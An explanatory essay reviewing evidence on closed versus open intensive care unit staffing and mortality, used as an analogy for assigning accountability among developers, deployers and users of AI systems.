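# Closed and open intensive care units as a model for supervising AI systems: one accountable overseer or many?

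## Who is in charge in an intensive care unit, and who is in charge of a deployed AI system

An intensive care unit treats hospital patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Nurses and physicians continuously monitor each patient's heart, breathing and blood pressure, and they run machines that support or replace organ function, such as ventilators for the lungs and dialysis machines for the kidneys. *The Start of a Good Innings, 50 Years of Intensive Care Medicine* (White, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Bjørn Ibsen, who worked in Copenhagen during the polio epidemic of the 1950s. A patient today may be on 20 medications and have blood tests every four to six hours, according to *Getting out of the 1950s* (Wunsch, 2020). *"Closed" Intensive Care Units and Other Models of Care*, Rothschild's review for a US health agency, put average mortality in intensive care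 at 12 to 17 per cent.

Most intensive care patients already have a doctor when they arrive, such as a surgeon, cardiologist or family physician, so every hospital has to decide who is in charge of their care from then on. In a closed unit, an intensivist (a physician trained in the care of critically ill patients) takes over primary responsibility for every patient, which means being accountable for all of that patient's care. In an open unit, each patient's own physician keeps primary responsibility and may consult an intensivist. Physicians have argued over the two models for about fifty years. People who supervise AI systems now face a similar choice, because several organisations are involved in one system and it is often unclear which of them is accountable for the result.

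### Four staffing arrangements

Peter Pronovost and colleagues sorted units into four arrangements in *Physician staffing patterns and clinical outcomes in critically ill patients* (2002), a review of 26 studies.

| Arrangement | Who has primary responsibility | What the intensivist does | Research category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed unit | Intensivist | Directs all care | High-intensity staffing |
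| Mandatory consultation unit | Patient's own physician | Must advise on every patient | High-intensity staffing |
| Elective consultation | Patient's own physician | Advises if asked | Low-intensity staffing |
| No intensivist | Patient's own physician | Nothing | Low-intensity staffing |

Pronovost's team found fewer deaths with high-intensity staffing, but that category includes both units where the intensivist directs care and units where the intensivist only advises. Rothschild calls mandatory consultation "co-management" and classes it as a kind of open unit. A hospital that requires consultation can therefore be grouped with closed units under one definition and with open units under the other.

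Closed units are the norm in most of the world. *The Impact of Hospital and ICU Organizational Factors on Outcome* (Sakr, Moreira and colleagues, 2014) covers 1,265 units, in 75 countries, that took part in a one-day survey of infections in 2007. According to *Too many cooks…*, a commentary in favour of closure, 83 per cent of those units were closed, with the highest share in Western Europe (89 per cent) and the lowest in North America (63 per cent). The commentary also cites later counts, in which 94 of 111 Canadian units, 216 of 335 Asian units and every unit in a British audit were closed.

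The North American figure for closed units is probably too high for the United States. Wilcox, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England*, write that most American units are open. The infection survey covered only hospitals that took part, and Canadian units, most of them closed, would raise the continental average. The split matters because researchers can compare the two arrangements within a country only if it has both.

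### One patient in two units

Ruth, an invented patient, is 64. On Monday night a surgeon removed a perforated section of her bowel. By Tuesday morning infection has reached her blood, her blood pressure is dropping and she is struggling to breathe.

If the hospital has a closed unit, the surgeon phones it and the intensivist on duty comes to examine Ruth. She gets a bed only if the intensivist agrees. Once she is admitted, the intensivist is her physician of record, orders the antibiotics and ventilator settings, and can change any of them without asking the surgeon. The surgeon still visits, checks the wound and says whether Ruth needs another operation. When her daughters want to know how she is doing, they ask the intensivist.

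Surgeons keep more of their role in some hospitals than in others. *The Impact of Closed ICUs on Neurosurgical Practice* describes units in which only critical care specialists may write orders, and reports a survey of American neurosurgeons from 2012 and 2013. Of 88 community neurosurgeons who answered about patients in units closed to them, 68 said they still took part in treatment decisions and orders, and 20 said they did not. Fewer than half of the surgeons contacted replied, and those with a grievance had more reason to, so the true share of excluded surgeons may be lower. Because surgeons often stay involved, some physicians prefer the term "high-intensity" to "closed", as *Cardiogenic Shock and the Role of Critical Care Cardiology* notes, but that term brings back the confusion in the table.

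In an open unit the surgeon admits Ruth under his own name, and he or his trainees write the orders. By eleven o'clock he is operating on someone else, so when Ruth's blood pressure falls again, the nurse has to ring the operating theatre and wait for an answer. He may ask an intensivist about the ventilator and a kidney specialist about her kidneys, but he is free to ignore their advice. The kidney specialist tells her daughters that her kidneys are recovering, and an hour later the surgeon tells them that she may die.

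*Too many cooks…* warns that relatives in this position may choose to believe the most hopeful account. It adds that in an open unit nobody is "quite sure who has final responsibility". The surgeon formally has it, so the complaint is about daily practice, and the commentary concedes that published data on family satisfaction are sparse. White and colleagues list advantages of open units, which are unbroken care from admission to discharge, less information lost in handovers, and the specialist's detailed knowledge of the patient's condition. Ruth's surgeon, for example, has seen the inside of her abdomen, while the intensivist has not.

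### The overseer is a post that someone always fills

Intensivists in a closed unit take turns, so no single doctor watches over every patient from admission to discharge. Rothschild put each stretch at one week to one month. Wunsch describes how the month-long stretches shortened to two weeks and then to one week. In a survey of 23 North American critical care organisations, the median limit was seven consecutive shifts, and in 109 Australian units the median stretch was five days.

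The pattern is clearest in England. All 162 units that answered Wilcox and colleagues' survey called themselves closed. Of the 158 that gave a number, 134 had six or more intensivists sharing the work, and 28 had at least twelve. Most units handed patients over twice a day. Only four reported an intensivist in the building at night, and in each of those the doctor was covering from another service. In the other units, a more junior physician stayed on site and an intensivist was on call.

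Wilcox and colleagues linked the survey to records of about 80,000 patients and found no relation between how many days in a row one intensivist covered a unit and deaths in hospital. In a randomised trial that Wunsch cites, intensivists who worked two weeks straight reported more burnout than those who had their weekends covered, but their patients had the same mortality and length of stay. But in 1999 the UK Audit Commission had found higher than expected mortality in units where intensivists worked separate sessions, such as every Tuesday morning, instead of whole weeks. Wilcox and colleagues suspect that standard routines for ventilated patients, which spread after 1999, have made frequent handovers less harmful. They also suggest that a newcomer may catch mistakes, since one hospital recorded fewer deaths among patients whom a physician from outside the regular team had covered at night.

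"One accountable overseer" means that exactly one person holds the post at any hour and everyone knows who it is, though that person can change every week.

### What closing a unit changes

Four things usually change on the day a unit closes.

- **Expertise.** Someone trained in intensive care now makes the decisions. van der Sluijs, van Slobbe-Bijlsma and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*, explain that referring physicians knew the patient's disease well but lacked knowledge of intensive care treatment.
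- **Primary responsibility.** One physician now answers for the whole of Ruth's care, including the parts that a kidney specialist or a surgeon carries out.
- **Authority.** The intensivist can give, change or stop orders without anyone else's consent.
- **Presence.** The intensivist is in the unit during the day with few duties elsewhere. Van der Sluijs and colleagues note that referring physicians did not provide cover seven days a week.

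Expertise, responsibility, authority and presence on the unit can be separated. A mandatory consultation unit adds expertise to every case while the patient's own physician keeps primary responsibility. An English intensivist keeps responsibility and authority overnight while at home. In the early studies of closing units, though, all of these changed together. Rothschild points out that the hospitals that went from open to closed had no full-time intensivists while they were open, so a later fall in deaths could be due to the new command structure or simply to having the specialists there. He called the mechanism of the benefit unknown, and some years later *The effect of an intensive care unit staffing model on tidal volume* still described the mechanisms as little understood.

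Switching to a closed unit can also bring changes unrelated to who is in charge. According to LITFL's *ICU Staffing*, a teaching page for clinicians, closed units tend to use more checklists and protocols and to have more experienced nurses, and more of them per patient. The number of nurses alone could explain some of the benefit. Sakr and colleagues found that a high ratio of nurses to patients was associated with a lower risk of death, independently of the other factors they measured.

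### Odds ratios, and why sicker patients can make good care look bad

Much of this research reports its results as odds ratios. If 20 of 100 patients die in one unit, the odds of death there are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 of 100 die in another, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.43, or 0.58, and a ratio below 1 means the odds of death are lower in the first unit. The relative risk is 20 per cent divided by 30 per cent, or 0.67, which means the death rate is a third lower in the first unit. Reading the odds ratio of 0.58 as "42 per cent fewer deaths" therefore overstates the benefit.

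A bigger trap lies in who the patients are. Here are two invented units with 100 patients each:

| | Closed unit | Open unit |
|---|---|---|
| Very sick patients | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| Less sick patients | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 18 of 100 died (18%) |

The closed unit has a lower death rate than the open unit for both kinds of patient, but its overall death rate is nearly twice as high because most of its patients were very sick to begin with. The raw odds ratio is 2.24. Comparing patients within each of the two groups and pooling the results gives an adjusted odds ratio of about 0.62. This procedure is called risk adjustment.

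Real studies use a statistical model to adjust for many things. Wilcox and colleagues adjusted for age, where the patient came from, the organ system affected, a score built from measurements such as blood pressure, and whether the patient had received CPR in the previous 24 hours. The odds of death were 2.55 times as high for patients who had received CPR. Adjustment can turn a null result into a clear one. In *Intensivist coverage and critically ill COVID-19 patient outcomes*, the raw odds ratio for patients under intensivists was 0.96, almost no difference, and the adjusted one was 0.72. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.74 to 1.25 before adjustment and from 0.62 to 0.83 after it. Only the adjusted range excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

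Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that were measured, and the staffing arrangement itself affects which patients an intensivist sees. Rothschild describes two opposite effects of letting intensivists control admission. They may turn away patients who are certain to die, which lowers the death rate, or keep beds for the sickest, which raises it. In units where the patient's own physician decides whether to involve an intensivist, the intensivist may get the cases that are going badly. NEJM Clinician, summarising a study of more than 100,000 American patients, reports that most of the units worked this way and that the intensivists' patients were more severely ill. A severity score captures some of that difference, but it doesn't include a surgeon's hunch that a patient needs an intensivist.

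### Developer, deployer and user

An AI system usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts it to use in its own service or work. The user operates it or relies on it. (EU law calls the developer the "provider" and gives provider and deployer separate duties.)

Suppose a home insurer buys access to a general language model and sets it up to summarise customers' letters for its claims staff. The developer knows what the model was trained on and how it scored in tests, and can retrain or withdraw it, but has never seen one of the insurer's letters. The insurer knows its policies and customers, writes the model's standing instructions, chooses which claims go through it and can switch it off, but cannot inspect the training data. The claims handler can read the original letter and disregard the summary, but can do little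 else.

One day a summary leaves out a customer's explanation that her house stood empty because she was in hospital. The handler refuses the claim under a rule about unoccupied homes, leaving the customer without money for her ceiling. The developer had warned buyers that summaries of long letters may be incomplete, and the insurer had told its staff to check the originals. But the handler had forty claims to clear that day, and the insurer had bought the tool so that she would not have to read every letter. The developer, the insurer and the handler each have a fair point.

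When many parties contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to say who is answerable for it. Theorists call this the problem of many hands. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, trace the term to a scholar named Thompson and say the difficulty exists "even in principle". Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, revisit a warning that Helen Nissenbaum, one of the paper's authors, gave about ordinary software in 1996, and argue that machine learning has made matters worse. Different people choose the data, define the task, train the model and monitor it afterwards. Companies then build on pre-trained models, which many people also helped to make, and use general-purpose models for specific jobs that their makers may not have had in mind. Cooper and colleagues are still more hopeful than Ryan, Porter and colleagues, because they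 regard tracing a harm back to its source as a technical challenge that people can meet.

Tracing the cause would not fully settle who is responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings. Ryan and colleagues separate causal responsibility (whose act brought the harm about), legal responsibility (who must pay or face punishment), moral responsibility (who deserves blame) and role responsibility (whose job it was). The claims handler is the easiest to blame because she made the last decision before the harm. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for outputs that she did not create and may not understand.

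An intensivist's primary responsibility is mainly role responsibility. It comes with the post, and everyone knows who holds it before anything goes wrong. Even in an open unit, Ruth's surgeon is responsible for her whole care, whether or not he is in the building. The insurer's arrangement has no such post. The developer has most of the expertise about the model, only the handler is present, authority is split three ways, and nobody has agreed to take responsibility for the whole.

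Intensive care can help show whether to put one party in charge of a deployed AI system only if patients do better in closed units and the reason is known. If they do better because a trained specialist is close by, then making one company answerable would copy the wrong part of the arrangement. If they do better because one person holds both responsibility and authority, then the usual division among developer, deployer and user is itself a hazard. Even then, the finding may not carry over from physicians treating the same patient to companies that share a model but never see the same case.

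## The conversions from open to closed units, and the studies that pooled them

Much of the early evidence for closed units came from hospitals that closed one and compared deaths before and after. The best known is the University of Chicago. Carson and colleagues (1996) followed 124 patients there during two months when the medical unit was open, and 121 during two months after it closed. (A medical unit treats illnesses such as sepsis or internal bleeding. Patients recovering from operations often go to a separate surgical unit.)

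A critical care team already gave daily advice when the Chicago unit was open, according to Anardi's *Physician Access to the ICU* (1997), a nurse's commentary on the study. After closure, the team took primary responsibility for every patient, and its trainees wrote all the orders. Responsibility and authority therefore changed more than expertise did. The team's presence probably changed too, since Rothschild counts Chicago among the hospitals that had no full-time intensivists before closure.

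The death rate rose from 22.6 per cent to 31.4 per cent after the unit changed from open to closed, but the patients were also much sicker. Carson's team scored them with APACHE II, which combines age, chronic illness and the worst readings from the first day in the unit to predict a group's death rate. The predicted rate was 25.2 per cent for the open unit and 40.1 per cent for the closed one. The standardised mortality ratio, which is actual deaths divided by predicted deaths, was 0.90 in the open unit and 0.78 in the closed one. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than predicted. Carson's team concluded from this comparison that closing the unit had improved outcomes.

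Those ratios rest on few deaths. About 38 patients died in the closed unit, and about 44 would have died at the open unit's ratio. Chance could easily produce a difference of six deaths. The predictions are also open to doubt, because doctors in the closed unit put in more arterial catheters, which measure blood pressure continuously. More frequent measurement catches more bad readings, and APACHE II uses the worst ones, so part of the difference in severity may come from closer monitoring.

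Survivors' average stay in the unit barely changed, from 3.9 to 3.7 days. After closure, 41 per cent of nurses were very confident in the judgment of the physician in charge, up from 7 per cent. But nearly a quarter of the trainees and senior physicians rated continuity of care as poor, up from none. Formal teaching time also fell by almost half.

Relias Media's *Resource Use in 'Open' and 'Closed' Intensive Care Units* describes two comparisons by Multz and colleagues (1998). Over almost four months, they tracked 280 patients in a closed medical unit and an open one, at two large hospitals in the same area. They also used the records of 306 patients to compare the closed unit before and after it changed from open to closed, with no other new care policy introduced. In both comparisons, patients in the closed unit spent fewer days on a ventilator and had shorter stays in the unit and in the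 hospital.

The effect on mortality was less clear. In Rothschild's table, the closed unit had 26 per cent fewer deaths than the open hospital and 19 per cent fewer than the same unit when it was open, but neither difference was statistically significant. The type of unit predicted death only when Multz's team pooled all the patients.

Mark Gladwin, a physician commenting for Relias Media, found it odd that the closed unit's patients also spent less time in the rest of the hospital. They spent 13 days there against 22 in the comparison between hospitals, and 16 against 21 in the comparison over time. These differences were not significant either, but they are large, and intensivists do not run the ordinary wards. Patients who leave intensive care in better shape may go home sooner, or, as Gladwin suspected, something besides closure may have shortened stays.

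### Surgical units in Zaandam and Seoul

Among the fully closed units in Rothschild's table, the largest reduction was in a surgical unit that switched to the closed model in the mid-1990s, with 58 per cent fewer deaths in the unit and 50 per cent fewer in hospital. Not all surgeons were persuaded. Rothschild cites the surgeon Trunkey, who called his 1999 article "An unacceptable concept", for the worry that an intensivist knows too little about the particular patient.

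The Zaandam Medical Centre in the Netherlands converted its seven-bed surgical unit from open to closed in 2000. *The impact of open versus closed format ICU admission practices*, by van der Sluis, Slagt and colleagues (2011; a different team from van der Sluijs and colleagues), compared 230 high-risk surgical patients from 1996 to 1998 with 228 from 2003 to 2005. A patient like Ruth, aged 64 with an emergency bowel operation, would have qualified. Hospital mortality fell from 25.7 to 15.8 per cent, although the later patients had higher predicted mortality, and the standardised mortality ratio fell from 1.4 to 0.7.

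Patients also stayed longer, the opposite of what Multz found. The average stay rose from 17 to 21 days in the hospital and from 2.5 to 4.8 days in the unit. Van der Sluis and colleagues suggest that sicker patients needed more time, and that some who would once have died now survived after a long stay.

In Zaandam, final responsibility for treatment passed from the surgeon to an intensivist, but much else changed too. A physician trained in critical care was in the unit at all hours. Intensivists began daily rounds and had a say in every admission. Surgeons started meeting regularly with lung and kidney physicians, a pharmacist and a microbiologist. The hospital kept the number of nurses the same, with four on each day shift and three on each evening and night shift, so extra nurses cannot explain the result, but any of the other changes might.

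A hospital of Ewha Womans University in Seoul closed its surgical unit in February 2020. In *Excellence of the closed intensive care unit system*, Baik, Yang and colleagues (2023) cite the anthropologist Joan Cassell's explanation that surgeons find closure hard because an operation creates something like a promise between surgeon and patient. Before closure, 4 of 191 patients died (2.1 per cent), and afterwards 11 of 560 did (2.0 per cent). After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.089, which would mean that closure cut the odds of death by 91 per cent.

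That number is not a believable measure of what closure does. It rests on 15 deaths, and its confidence interval runs from 0.014 to 0.568. The adjustment also included norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, which 5.8 per cent of patients received before closure and 41.6 per cent after it. The later patients were sicker by their severity scores, but the new team may also have used the drug more readily. If so, adjusting for it makes the later patients look sicker than they were and exaggerates the benefit of closure.

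A unit may not need to close fully to reduce mortality about as much as Zaandam did. *Effect of organizational structure of the ICU on the prognosis* (Taniguchi and Okajima, 2013) describes Kanazawa University Hospital in Japan, which moved to a "semi-closed" format in 2009. Mortality among about 3,100 high-risk surgical patients fell from 9.9 to 6.6 per cent, a drop of a third, compared with 39 per cent in Zaandam. Cardiac units have had mixed results. *Cardiogenic Shock and the Role of Critical Care Cardiology* describes one conversion, with 4,000 patients, where the adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.69, and another, with nearly 670 patients, where mortality did not change significantly.

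### General progress, and the trial nobody has run

Medicine improves whether or not a hospital closes its unit. Between Zaandam's two periods, doctors got better at managing fluids, pain and blood sugar, and new drugs against infection became available. Van der Sluis and colleagues say this trend biased their result. To judge the size of the trend, they looked at Dutch intensive care as a whole, where the standardised mortality ratio fell from 1.03 in 1999 to 0.87 in 2004.

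That is a fall of about 16 per cent in five years. At the same pace, the ratio would fall by about a fifth over the seven years between the midpoints of Zaandam's two periods, but Zaandam's ratio fell by half. So the national trend explains some, but not most, of the improvement. However, a unit with a ratio of 1.4 was doing much worse than the country as a whole, so it had more room to catch up and might have done so under any serious reorganisation.

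A unit that closes might have improved anyway, so the usual remedy is to follow a second unit that stays open throughout and see how much it improves. Half of the original studies that Rothschild reviewed compared a unit with its own past, and none of them had such a control. Multz came closest, with data on one unit before and after it closed and on an open unit during the later period. The open unit's earlier data are missing, so we can't tell how much it improved over the same time.

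A staffing change that is later reversed also helps separate the effect of staffing from that of steady medical progress. In Otsu, Japan, a hospital lost its full-time intensivists in the summer of 2019 and hired a new one the following April. Fujii, Hirota and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical impact of physician staffing transition in intensive care units*, matched 200 patients from each of the three periods by severity. Hospital mortality fell from 24.5 per cent to 17.5 per cent after the intensivists left, and was again 17.5 per cent after the new one arrived. The differences were not significant, and the study was too small to rule out a substantial benefit or a moderate harm from intensivists.

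Running both models at once avoids the time problem. A South African hospital did this in separate wards when COVID-19 filled its beds, as *An open intensive care unit (ICU) model is a viable option* reports. But someone still has to decide which patient goes to which ward, and that choice can make the two groups different from the start.

Only random assignment would deal with both problems, and no one has run a randomised trial of closure. Yang, Du and Shao (2019), in *Mortality rate and other clinical features observed in Open vs closed format*, would have included randomised trials but had only observational studies to work with. Fujii and colleagues call random assignment of patients to intensivists or other physicians "neither practical nor ethical".

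The practical objection is a good one if the trial assigns individual patients, because closure is a rule for a whole unit and an intensivist who runs half the beds will influence care in the other half. But researchers could assign hospitals instead, drawing lots among twenty open units to decide which ten close this year and which ten close in two years. Since most American units are open anyway, nobody would lose care they now receive. The ethical objection is strongest for someone already convinced that closure saves lives, but the trial would be testing whether it does. Researchers have randomised intensivists' work schedules, so hospitals do sometimes agree to staffing trials.

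### What the pooled studies compared

Because the available studies are small and imperfect, reviewers have combined them in meta-analyses, which average the results and usually give larger studies more weight. Averaging reduces the role of chance but not of a bias that the studies share. If twenty hospitals each mistake ten years of general progress for an effect of closing the unit, the average will contain the same error.

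*Physician staffing patterns and clinical outcomes in critically ill patients*, the 2002 review by Pronovost's team, covers studies published up to September 2001. High-intensity staffing had a relative risk of 0.61 for death in the unit (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.71 for death in hospital (0.62 to 0.82). In a hospital where 15 of every 100 intensive care patients die, a relative risk of 0.71 would mean about 11 deaths instead of 15. Hospital mortality was lower with high-intensity staffing in 16 of 17 studies. All 26 studies in the review were observational, and 20 of them covered only one unit.

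The review's high-intensity category includes both closed units and units with mandatory consultation, so the review cannot show how much of the benefit is due to closure. The relative risk of 0.71 could result if both arrangements cut deaths by 29 per cent, or if one cut them by 40 per cent and the other by much less. Carson's open unit, where a critical care team advised every day, was already close to mandatory consultation. To isolate the effect of closure, researchers need to compare intensivists who advise with intensivists who are in charge, as a later study in Seoul did with the same two doctors.

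White and colleagues lean towards expertise as the explanation. They think the most important element may be that someone trained in intensive care treats the patient or at least sees them daily, and they say outcomes improve even when an intensivist "merely consults" every day.

Wilcox, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *Do Intensivist Staffing Patterns Influence Hospital Mortality Following ICU Admission?*, also pooled studies, 52 in all. They used the same combined category, so their review cannot isolate the effect of closing a unit either. The benefit was smaller this time, with a relative risk of 0.83 for death in hospital and a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, which only just excludes no effect. They did not adjust for how sick the patients were. If high-intensity units had the sicker patients, as in Chicago, the true benefit could be larger.

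The results also varied by date of publication:

| Studies published | Relative risk of death in hospital | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 0.74 | 0.63–0.87 |
| 1990–1999 | 0.96 | 0.69–1.3 |
| 2000–2009 | 0.70 | 0.54–0.90 |
| 2010–2012 | 1.2 | 0.84–1.8 |

The last row is weak evidence that the advantage had disappeared, because it covers under three years, its interval is wide, and the 1990s had also shown almost no effect before the benefit returned. If the advantage did disappear, the reason may have been that other clinicians had learned the intensivists' methods from written protocols. The relative risk also differed by type of unit, at 0.76 in combined medical and surgical units and 1.1 in purely medical units. Wilcox and colleagues say the benefit was concentrated in surgical and combined units, but the surgical figure of 0.84 has an interval from 0.44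 to 1.6, so only the combined units give clear support. The largest American study, which used the Project IMPACT database, had by then found higher mortality among patients whom intensivists managed.

The journal *Intensive Care Medicine* published two articles on the proposition *Evidence supports the superiority of closed ICUs for patients and families* (2017), one headed "Yes" and the other "No". The "No" article starts with the concession that the superiority of a trained intensivist seems obvious.

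Yang and colleagues compared closed units with open ones by pooling five studies of 6,160 patients treated between 1992 and 2007. They selected the studies from more than 45,000 search results. The odds of death were 1.31 times as high in open units, which is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.76 for closed units. The interval around the 1.31 was 1.17 to 1.48, or 1.09 to 1.59 under a method that allows the true effect to differ between hospitals.

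Three of the five studies are Carson's, Multz's and the one from Zaandam, so the meta-analysis partly repeats evidence already described. Those three together included at most 1,289 patients, so most of the weight falls on the other two, one from a surgical unit in Thailand and one that compared intensivists advising in an open unit with intensivists in charge of a closed one. Yang and colleagues write that their results "proved" the advantage of care led by intensivists, which is too strong. They acknowledge that small studies tend to exaggerate benefits, that the patients' other illnesses were poorly reported, and that most of the studies did not report who covered the unit around the clock.

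The largest meta-analysis is *Comparison of the clinical features in open and closed format intensive care units*, by Vahedian-Azimi, Rahimibashar and colleagues (2021). According to White and colleagues, it covers 90 studies and 444,402 patients over 30 years, and found lower unit and hospital mortality in closed units but no reduction in overall mortality or length of hospital stay. The hospital and overall mortality results may differ because they come from different sets of studies, since the meta-analysis treated total mortality as a separate outcome and studies vary in which deaths they count. Deaths after discharge could also cancel part of the gain. White and colleagues conclude that the question of which model is better for patients "has proven difficult to answer".

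### Sepsis patients in 27 Korean units

*Closed intensive care units and sepsis patient outcomes* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared closed and open units in Korea, using data on 537 adults with sepsis who were in 27 units on any of four days in 2019. The nine closed units had 174 of the patients, and the 18 open units had 363. Only the unit's own doctors could write orders in the closed units, while the open units had an intensivist available for consultation.

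In the closed units, 24.7 per cent of patients died before leaving the unit, against 33.1 per cent in the open ones. The raw odds ratio was 0.665, and it fell to 0.594 after adjustment for age, sex and organ failure. The full model, which also adjusted for treatments such as ventilation and for orders not to resuscitate, gave 0.576, with an interval of 0.342 to 0.970. Doctors make those decisions after admission, and the type of unit may influence them, so adjusting for them can hide or create an effect. Here the extra adjustments barely changed the odds ratio.

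Hospital mortality was 37.5 per cent for the closed units and 44.0 per cent for the open ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mortality in the unit is the weaker measure, because a unit can lower it by sending dying patients to a ward. This does not appear to have happened on a large scale, since 17 of the 131 patients who left a closed unit alive (13 per cent) died by day 90, compared with 28 of 243 (12 per cent) for the open units. The gap at 90 days was still about six percentage points, but the study was too small to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

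The closed units also had more nurses. In those units, 72.4 per cent of patients were treated at a ratio of one nurse to two patients, compared with 34.2 per cent in the other units. Sakr and colleagues' survey had made nurse staffing a plausible rival explanation, but the association with closure remained when Jeon and colleagues included the nursing ratio in their full model. Nursing ratios were also almost identical for patients who survived the unit and those who died there. However, only nine units were closed, so any other feature their hospitals shared could still explain the result, and the model could not distinguish one hospital from another.

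The closed units were also no more likely than the open units to complete every step of the standard early treatment for sepsis within three hours (44.3 per cent of patients against 46.8 per cent). Doctors carried out most of those steps before patients reached the unit. After admission, the closed units used more dialysis and similar treatments, and their patients spent a median of 11 days on ventilators, against 14 in the open units. Jeon and colleagues suggest that such differences, together with the nursing, may partly explain the better survival. An earlier study, *The effect of an intensive care unit staffing model on tidal volume*, found that closed units gave patients with injured lungs smaller, gentler breaths from the ventilator, but that this did not account for their lower mortality.

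Because the study counted whoever was in the unit on a given day, it also mostly covers long stays. A patient who stays for a month is far more likely to be counted than one who dies or recovers within two days. The study therefore provides little evidence about the first hours, when having an intensivist on hand might matter most.

Other Asian studies of sepsis disagree with each other. *Treatment of patients with sepsis in a closed intensive care unit* (Ogura, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018) found nearly the same raw mortality in Japanese closed and open units, 33.1 and 33.2 per cent. But among 702 pairs of patients matched for severity and treatment, survival was 71.8 per cent in closed units and 65.2 per cent in open ones. Japanese hospitals usually count units with mandatory consultation as open, so this comparison bears on closure more directly than the American reviews do, though each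 unit classified itself as closed or open. A later Japanese study that Jeon and colleagues cite and an earlier study of several Asian countries both found similar hospital mortality in closed and open units.

### The Leapfrog standard

The Leapfrog Group represents Fortune 500 corporations and other large American purchasers of health care. In 2000, two years before Pronovost's review appeared, it made staffing intensive care units with intensivists one of three safety measures in its purchasing principles. These principles have no legal force, but a hospital that ignores them may lose patients whose care the purchasers pay for.

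According to Rothschild, Young and Birkmeyer estimated how many lives intensivists could save. They assumed that 12 per cent of intensive care patients die and that 85 per cent of urban units had no intensivist in charge, which gave about 360,000 deaths a year in those units. If intensivists reduced those deaths by 15 per cent, they would save nearly 54,000 people a year.

The 15 per cent was meant to be cautious, since it was the lowest figure in the studies Young and Birkmeyer had reviewed. But if none of those studies separated the effect of staffing from general progress, even the lowest figure is not a cautious estimate.

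Leapfrog's measure called for intensivists but also left open who should be in charge. Rothschild, reviewing the evidence soon afterwards, thought it fairly clear that intensivists helped but could not say whether they should advise, share the management or take over. He was more worried about whether hospitals could find enough of them. Jeon and colleagues cite a more recent American study in which about a third of units still had no intensivist regularly available.

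South Korea has used public money for the same purpose since August 2015, making extra payments to hospitals that employ trained intensivists. *Trained intensivist coverage and survival outcomes in critically ill patients* (Oh and Song, 2023) found that 41.1 per cent of the country's critically ill patients were in such hospitals, and that patients in closed units with trained intensivists had lower mortality both in hospital and a year after admission. Like Leapfrog's standard, the payments depend on whether a hospital employs intensivists, not on how much authority it gives them.

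## Studies in which intensivists made no difference or did worse

The largest American study of whether intensivists reduce deaths found more deaths under intensivists. Leapfrog and the South Korean government both encouraged hospitals to hire intensivists because they expected fewer deaths. The study's lead researcher, Mitchell Levy, ran the medical intensive care unit at Rhode Island Hospital and was president-elect of the Society of Critical Care Medicine. He said in a radio interview, ReachMD's *Association Between Critical Care Management and Patient Mortality in Intensive Care Unit*, that he had seen the study as a chance to prove in 100,000 patients that intensivists improve outcomes.

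### The Project IMPACT analysis

The data came from Project IMPACT, a database the society had set up to compare American units. Trained nurses at each hospital recorded whether an intensivist managed a patient for all, part or none of the stay. Levy and colleagues analysed the records from 2000 to 2004 in *Association between critical care physician management and patient mortality* (2008). They left out about 30,000 patients with missing data. They also left out about 5,000 whom an intensivist had managed for part of the stay, because the records did not show whether the intensivist had come on the first day or when the patient was already dying. That left 101,832 patients in 123 units at 100 hospitals.

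Intensivists managed at least 95 per cent of patients in 23 of the units, according to McFeely's *Does Intensivist Management Improve Patient Outcomes in The ICU?* (2008), a commentary by the head of a Californian hospital's critical care units. They managed fewer than 5 per cent in 21 units, and in the other 79 the patient's own physician chose whether to involve one. Any physician whom the hospital recognised as a critical care specialist counted as an intensivist; NEJM Clinician gives burn surgeons as an example. But the physician had to be responsible for the patient's overall care, so giving advice did not count. The 23 units were therefore close to closed units in practice.

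In those 23 units, the standardised mortality ratio for patients under intensivists was 1.09 (confidence interval 1.05 to 1.13), or 9 per cent more deaths than predicted. In the 21 units that hardly used intensivists, the ratio for patients without one was 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94), or 9 per cent fewer. Raschke (2011) reports in *September 2011 Critical Care Journal Club* that, after further adjustment, the odds ratio for death under an intensivist was 1.40. If 12 of every 100 patients die under other doctors, that odds ratio means about 16 die under intensivists.

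A gap that large in so many patients is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the intensivists did harm, or their patients differed in ways that Levy's team had not fully adjusted for.

### The severity score and the propensity score

Levy's team knew that intensivists had the sicker patients and used two scores to adjust for it. One, a severity score, was an expanded version of SAPS II, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score. Like APACHE II, SAPS II uses measures such as age and blood pressure to predict the risk of death.

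The propensity score estimates how likely a patient is to get an intensivist. Levy's team built it from factors that tend to accompany a referral, such as arriving on a ventilator, bleeding in the gut or having a stroke. The fairest comparison is between two patients with the same score, only one of whom got an intensivist. Ruth, who is struggling to breathe with falling blood pressure, would probably score high on both measures.

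The difference in mortality was smallest among the sickest patients. *Controversy in the ICU* (2008), an interview with Levy in Today's Hospitalist, reports that very sick patients were 18 per cent more likely to die in hospital if an intensivist managed them, while the least sick were more than two and a half times as likely to die if an intensivist did.

This pattern fits the idea that intensivists overtreat people who need little treatment, but hidden differences between patients could also produce it. A surgeon who hands over a patient with good scores has probably noticed a problem that the scores don't reflect. Handing over a patient with terrible scores is much weaker evidence of a hidden problem, because almost any surgeon would do it.

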